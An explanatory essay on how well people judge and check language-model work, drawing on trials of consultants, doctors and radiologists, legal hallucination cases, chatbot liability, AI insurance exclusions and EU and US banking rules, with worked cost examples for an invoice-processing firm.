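A person's track record also stays informative for longer than a model's. An accountant's abilities change slowly, so last year's work is a good guide to this year's. A developer can replace a model overnight under the same product name. A firm that has stopped checking invoices from regular suppliers could therefore check them again for a while after each update. On the earlier figures, this costs $4.60 for each invoice that didn't need checking, or $2,300 for 500. If the update had reduced the model's accuracy on those invoices to 95%, checking them would save the firm $15 per invoice, which would cover the $2,300 within about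 150 invoices.

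## How well people judge and check a model's work

The invoice firm's profit depended on someone choosing well which invoices to give the model, and on an employee catching 80% of its mistakes. Researchers have tested people on both tasks, and the results give firms good reason to measure these abilities instead of assuming them.

### Deciding what to give the model

People judge a model by watching it handle a few requests and guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

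For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a program could learn fairly well from their responses. The program predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time.

These habits work with people, who can usually do the easier tasks in a subject if they can do the harder ones. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic. The second also solves multivariable calculus problems but fails at the easier single-variable ones. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and reasonably gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model answers two-thirds of the questions it is given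 correctly, while the first answers all of its questions correctly, even though the second is at least as good on every question.

Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, misled people in this way. It correctly answered a question about which position Claire was playing after some footballers had swapped places, but got an almost identical question about Alice wrong. It also answered an economics question about income and saving but failed at a sum with single-digit numbers.

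The team then measured how well eight models matched people's expectations. For each question, y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is a person's confidence that it would be right, and α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Someone with these costs should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is again 96.2% for the invoice firm. The researchers added up the model's scores and divided the sum by the highest possible total.

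GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at thresholds of 50% (0.569) and 90%. At 99% it had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose for them, because people become overconfident.

That conclusion needs some care because the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the confidence figures came from the program, not from people judging GPT-4. At the 99% threshold, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers the model got wrong, because dividing by the highest possible total removes nearly all the credit for making fewer mistakes. So the result suggests that GPT-4's mistakes fell slightly more often where people trusted it, but GPT-4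 could still have made fewer mistakes overall.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Microsoft Research, tested how people react when a tool fails at tasks that look easy. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

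Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, its value to them would have fallen much further, from 45 cents to 25. They may have bid low after a single mistake because they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted they could.

The researchers had predicted that mistakes on easy diagrams would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Participants who saw mistakes on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw mistakes on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). A real difference of two or three cents is still possible, and two extra mistakes lowered bids by about that much.

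Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly. For example, people trust calculators even though calculators can't hold a conversation. The diagrams in the demonstration were roughly ordered by complexity, which helped people notice the pattern, but office tasks seldom come in such a helpful order.

People can also misjudge whether AI is worth using. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 24 tasks, with an easy and a harder version of each kind, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. It found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, a mistake that usually wastes only time.

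### Consultants with GPT-4

Giving a model the wrong task does more harm when the person also trusts the result. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 study that tested this on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at this work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders rated their answers about 30% higher than those of the group without AI, or 34% higher for consultants who had also received the prompting materials. Consultants who had done worse on a similar task beforehand gained the most.

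The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from staff interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Time saved |
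|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% |
| GPT-4 and prompting materials | 60% | 30% |

On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points. This single task was chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result shows how much using the model can reduce accuracy on such a task, but not how often such tasks come up. A current model might well read the interview notes correctly. But the participants were skilled people doing a familiar kind of work, and many still missed a mistake that most of their colleagues avoided without AI.

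A manager would have had trouble spotting the bad recommendations. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 5.95, and wrong ones averaged 5.33. Using AI raised the score of wrong recommendations by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 typically scored higher than a correct one written without it.

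### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

The consultants knew their subject, but the participants in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) mostly had to rely on the model for medical knowledge. The Oxford team gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

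When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

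The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, down from 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants often left out important details that an experienced doctor would have asked about. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

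The larger loss came afterwards, when participants had a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

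Inconsistent advice made the job harder. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam benchmarks and simulated users, the usual substitutes for testing with people, both failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study. When the team replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

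The participants read about an illness they did not have, and a frightened patient might take more care or less. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. A hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot would have to test it with patients.

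### How readily people accept wrong answers

Researchers call it overreliance when people trust a model more than its abilities justify. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the term both to accepting wrong answers and to handing over decisions that a person should have kept. The people in the *Nature* study who accepted wrong answers to questions they recognised as hard were overrelying in the first sense.

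To measure how well people check a model's work, experimenters usually plant mistakes in it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that put plausible false statements into a model's answers and counted how many appeared in people's finished work. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, those of the 77 participants who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first. Those who relied on it least read carefully and moved through the material in small steps. An employer could look for the same signs in its own records. But people already inclined to trust the model may copy more because of that trust, in which case banning copying wouldn't help much.

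Expertise offers only partial protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
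|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated and wasn't a language model, and ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists unusually trusting. But they had the evidence in front of them throughout.

### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is a notice that the model can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one in a randomised trial on clinical decisions and found that it failed. This isn't surprising, because a notice that appears under every answer can't help a reader tell which ones to check. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) recommends that firms also keep audit trails and set up reviews for high-stakes uses.

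Training costs more, and its results are mixed. The consultants who received prompting materials did slightly better than the other GPT-4 users on the shoe tasks but worse on the brand task, which 60% of them answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of the others. The difference on the brand task is uncertain (p = 0.08). If it is real, learning to get more out of GPT-4 may have made the consultants more willing to accept its answer.

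Doctors seem to need some preparation to benefit from a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

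A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 doctors who had all received training in AI. Those with access to the model did 27.5 percentage points better than those without it. Because both groups were trained, this difference measures the effect of access, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a university talk, attributes it to the training. The contrast with the earlier trial is consistent with a benefit from training, but the doctors and cases were different too.

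Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult advice from GPT-4o, which was free of errors for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice and that those given flawed advice scored significantly lower. KAUST puts the difference at 14 points.

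KAUST describes the 14-point fall as relative to doctors without AI, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports it relative to doctors given error-free AI advice. The 14 points therefore combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't separate the two.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

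An explanation might help a reader find a mistake if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy and medium ones, perhaps because people could solve those about as quickly as read an explanation.

An explanation of a medical diagnosis is often no easier to check than the diagnosis itself. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer from a model did no better after also seeing its reasoning.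 The margins of error were very wide, so this is only weak evidence that showing the reasoning doesn't help.

A more promising method is to show how much confidence each answer deserves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

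This requires three extra model queries per case, which is little compared with a doctor's time. The trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect, because the doctors saw either both or neither. The lights may also miss errors that all three models share.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning light look more dependable than it would in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights mark a wrong one, but if only 5% are wrong, that share falls to 30%. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong when the light turns red may start to ignore it.

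### Judging before seeing the answer

Some designs require people to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, because a person who reaches a conclusion first can't have copied it from the model. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such requirements can reduce overreliance, but that people liked the most effective versions least. A company that judges its software by user satisfaction might well remove these requirements.

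Judging a case before seeing a model's output doesn't guarantee a good final judgement. The doctors in the blood disease study did this, but when the model's answer was misleading, their second answers were often unchanged or worse. A doctor who kept her answer may have been right to ignore the model, but one whose answer got worse gave up a better judgement of her own.

The main drawback of having people work before they see the model's answer is that they do the whole job. In the invoice example, the employee can process an invoice for $12 with 99% accuracy. If she then compares her result with the model's, the firm gains about $7.74 an invoice, assuming that the two make independent mistakes and that settling disagreements costs nothing. Checking the model's answer directly costs $5 and gains the firm $9 if she catches 80% of the errors. But if seeing the model's answer first lowers her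 catch rate below about 75%, the firm does better when she processes the invoice before seeing it. If her catch rate fell to 45.5%, the very experienced radiologists' accuracy after a wrong suggestion, the direct check would gain less than 40 cents.

Few firms could afford to have all their work done twice. They could instead ask for an independent judgement on a random sample of cases, or on the kinds of case where mistakes do the most harm.

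### Whether experience helps

People who use a model every day might gradually learn where it fails. Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalisations may change as they understand language models better, and recommend collecting the same judgements again over time. The trials described here don't show how much people learn, because none followed people through months of work with one model. The radiologists' experience was in reading mammograms, and that experience helps them recognise a wrong suggestion but not predict when one will come.

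Learning also depends on finding out about mistakes. An employee who accepts a wrong invoice total and never hears about it will become more confident in the model. A firm can correct this by planting errors, as the experimenters did. It could slip 100 invoices with known mistakes into an employee's normal work, at a checking cost of $500, and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. If she catches 60, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At 60%, the firm gains $4 an invoice instead of the $9 it had counted on. The planted errors should be ones the model really made, because an employee who spots typing mistakes well may still miss a plausible total from the wrong supplier.

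## Errors, liability and rules in medicine, law and business

Most experiments on how people check a model's work use invented cases, so a missed mistake harms no one, whereas in a clinic, a court or a business somebody has to bear the loss it causes. These settings also show whether test scores predict what happens once people rely on a model.

### Clinics in Kenya

Leading models can answer more than 90% of medical licensing questions correctly, but their scores fall when researchers alter the questions. Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. A language model reads their notes as they write and warns them of possible mistakes.

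*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, they found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably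 reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the other.

The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the true benefit may be zero. The model cost about four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each avoided failure cost about $8 in model fees, a price few medical treatments match.

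The tool did improve the clinicians' notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. Better notes may not mean better care, and they could explain some of the improvement in the earlier study if the doctors who rated the visits relied on the notes.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified 71.6% of the time.

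Bad advice sometimes reached the final notes as well. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Reviewers judged that the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, yet they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A clinic that measured only agreement with guidelines would have thought the tool almost perfect. The tool also removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, but calculating its net effect on safety would require knowing how serious each harm was.

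Penda could have found the harmful advice before deployment by running the model on old records and having doctors grade the results, but this wouldn't have shown how its staff would respond to the advice. Rare harms are even harder to find. Simulations based on the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

A model's stated confidence may not help staff decide which advice to follow, even when the model does as well as specialists. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care doctors at predicting a dangerous complication of a brain bleed. The model's predictions were no worse than the doctors' in the main analysis, but its confidence score was not a reliable guide to accuracy.

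### Invented cases in court

Mistakes are easier to prove in law, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Legal publishers sell research tools meant to prevent this by retrieving real documents before the model answers. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates cover much more than invented cases. They tested the tools in 2024, and current versions may do better.

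A law firm could have discovered a problem of this size with a test of 20 questions. If a tool fails on 17% of questions, the chance that it answers all 20 without a failure is 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. The firm would need questions about as hard as those Magesh and colleagues used, and a lawyer who could recognise a wrong answer.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and it stood at 117 partway through the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

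The count can't measure how often AI makes mistakes in legal work. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right. The decline could also come from lawyers checking their citations more often.

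A program that only confirms that a cited case exists will miss every misdescription of a real case, because finding those requires reading the judgment. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misdescriptions of real ones. The exact shares deserve some caution because they come from a commercial source.

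### Who pays for the mistake

Courts have generally held the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did his next brief.

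Judge Katherine Failla did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they must verify what they file. In February 2026 she entered judgment without a trial against the lawyer's client, who presumably had no way to know that the citations were false. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Courts are more lenient when a mistake is isolated. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer had copied two fake cases from someone else's brief. The judges only admonished him, because he was sorry, the errors were unintentional and nobody disputed the legal point. They added that, whatever the future of AI in litigation, their concern was with trained lawyers who fail to check. On that reasoning, a lawyer could not excuse a false citation by proving that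 the tool is right 99% of the time.

Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a Mississippi judge issued an order citing a non-existent decision and statements by fictitious people, after a law clerk used AI. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled an injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, partly because of the invented material and partly because, it said, the original judge had ignored and manipulated the law.

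Businesses can be liable for what a chatbot tells their customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying the ticket, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements.

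A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The conversation happened before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would also apply to one that did. Air Canada could probably have found the error by asking the chatbot about each of its fare rules and comparing the answers with its policy pages.

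The consulting firm Deloitte lost more over a report for Australia's employment department. According to Paoli (2025) in *Fortune*, the report contained references to non-existent research papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte replaced the July 2025 report in September with a version that corrected the references, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

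Language models were already known to invent references, so Deloitte could have foreseen the problem without a new test. An employee could have found the nonexistent references by looking up every one. Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract, and the department bore any further costs of the faulty report.

The model's developer did not have to pay in any of these cases. A firm that deploys a model therefore has to plan for the full loss from each error, even when it cannot see the developer's test results.

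### Why insurers are excluding AI

An insurer would need the same missing figure to price this risk. Suppose a firm wants cover for 10,000 unchecked invoices a year, and each error loses it $500. At 99.9% accuracy the expected loss is $5,000, and at 92% it is $400,000. If the insurer can't tell accurate models from inaccurate ones and charges everyone a price in between, firms with accurate models will find the cover too expensive. As they leave, the average loss per insured firm rises and the insurer has to raise the price again.

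Insurers also depend on customers not all claiming at once, but customers who use the same faulty model may all claim together. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, in the newsletter insuranceintel, adds that it can be hard to tell which supplier caused a failure, particularly when nobody kept the prompts or a record of the model's version.

Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its errors by default. Jones Day (2026) suggests that a company might claim for some AI losses under cyber, professional liability or property insurance. Fenwick describes insurers moving away from this ambiguity, sometimes by covering AI explicitly but more often by excluding it.

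In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. They apply to claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). The definition of generative AI quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system that can create text, images or code.

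These exclusions probably wouldn't affect a claim over a faulty consulting report, which normally falls under professional liability insurance. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley might, because it applies to professional liability policies, as well as directors' and officers' and fiduciary policies. It rules out claims over almost any use of AI, including a policyholder's failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

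It isn't yet clear how many firms have lost cover. In July 2026 someone who helped write the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to provide the first real indication. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal thought some insurers would instead cover AI for an extra premium.

A few companies already sell insurance against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla began offering it in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. This insurance gives a firm a financial reason to measure its model, because nobody can show that performance has fallen without a record of earlier performance.

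### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't require anyone to prove that a model understands its work. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. An amendment in 2026 postponed the providers' duties to December 2027 for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

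The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so much depends on what counts as appropriate. For a narrow task, a provider can produce the required figure with existing methods. If a triage model is about 95% accurate, measuring this to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1,800 marked cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A separate figure for children would require about the same number of additional cases, and so would a new measurement after a major update. Collecting these cases is expensive but possible, though the results would cover only the hospitals that supplied them.

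Consistency is harder to demonstrate than accuracy because a provider can't test every wording a nurse might use, and a general assistant has no fixed set of cases to sample. A firm can therefore give good evidence of accuracy for a narrow use, but no current measurement can guarantee consistent performance on unfamiliar cases.

In April 2026, three American bank regulators issued new guidance on how banks should validate and monitor statistical models. One of them was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are too new and change too fast.

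The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, partly filled this gap with a framework for the agency's examiners. (US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI, so the title doesn't refer to superhuman systems.) The OCC advises that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple program that can move money may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

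A bank can apply this principle without knowing its model's error rate, because it can often estimate how much damage a wrong payment would do. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists factors in the OCC's sample scoring method, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. Instant credit decisions fall in the most critical of four tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting falls in the second most critical.

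Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new duties. Under the framework, however, a single round of validation may not be enough when a system's answers vary or its developer changes it. The framework also draws attention to whether the staff who oversee a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank could test that ability by planting errors.

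### Limited forms of deployment

Firms that can't establish a model's reliability can still limit what it does. Most commonly, the model writes a draft and a professional checks and signs it. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it prevents errors only if the professional checks the draft, which the lawyer in the New York trademark case didn't do. At Penda, the clinician writes first and the model then comments. A clinician who ignores the model is no worse off than before, but some harmful advice still reached the final notes.

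Restricting the model to a narrow task makes testing easier and prevents some errors. The OCC suggests that banks limit what automated systems tell customers about topics like fees and interest rates, and require verification where mistakes would do more harm. An airline could go further by having its chatbot show the exact text of the fare policy instead of paraphrasing it. The chatbot might still show the wrong policy, but it couldn't invent a 90-day period for claims. However, customers with unusual questions will have to wait for a person more often.

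A staged release begins with a few users or low-risk cases and expands if the results are good. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has asked how its examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. One sign of a controlled experiment is a pilot large enough to reveal the failures that matter. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases, a pilot of 500 cases has a 61% chance of including none. If the firm then expands to 50,000 cases, it should expect about 50. Expanding in smaller steps, with a check after each, would reveal the problem sooner.

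Continued monitoring can catch faults that appear after release, provided someone has the power to stop the system. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) mentions kill switches for agents that act incorrectly, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds procedures for reversing harmful actions. Citing anonymous sources, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US agencies want to know how banks would shut down autonomous systems.

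Monitoring prevents more loss when a firm checks more of the work. Suppose the invoice firm checks a random 5% of results and stops the model after finding ten errors. Even if its employee catches every error in the results she checks, the model will by then have made about 200 (10/0.05), at a cost of $100,000. Checking 20% would reduce this to about 50 errors and $25,000, but the checking would cost four times as much for each day the model runs. If the firm can recover wrong payments, it may undo much of the damage by stopping the model and tracing the errors. A hospital can't do the same for a patient whom the model has wrongly sent home, so it needs a check before the decision takes effect.
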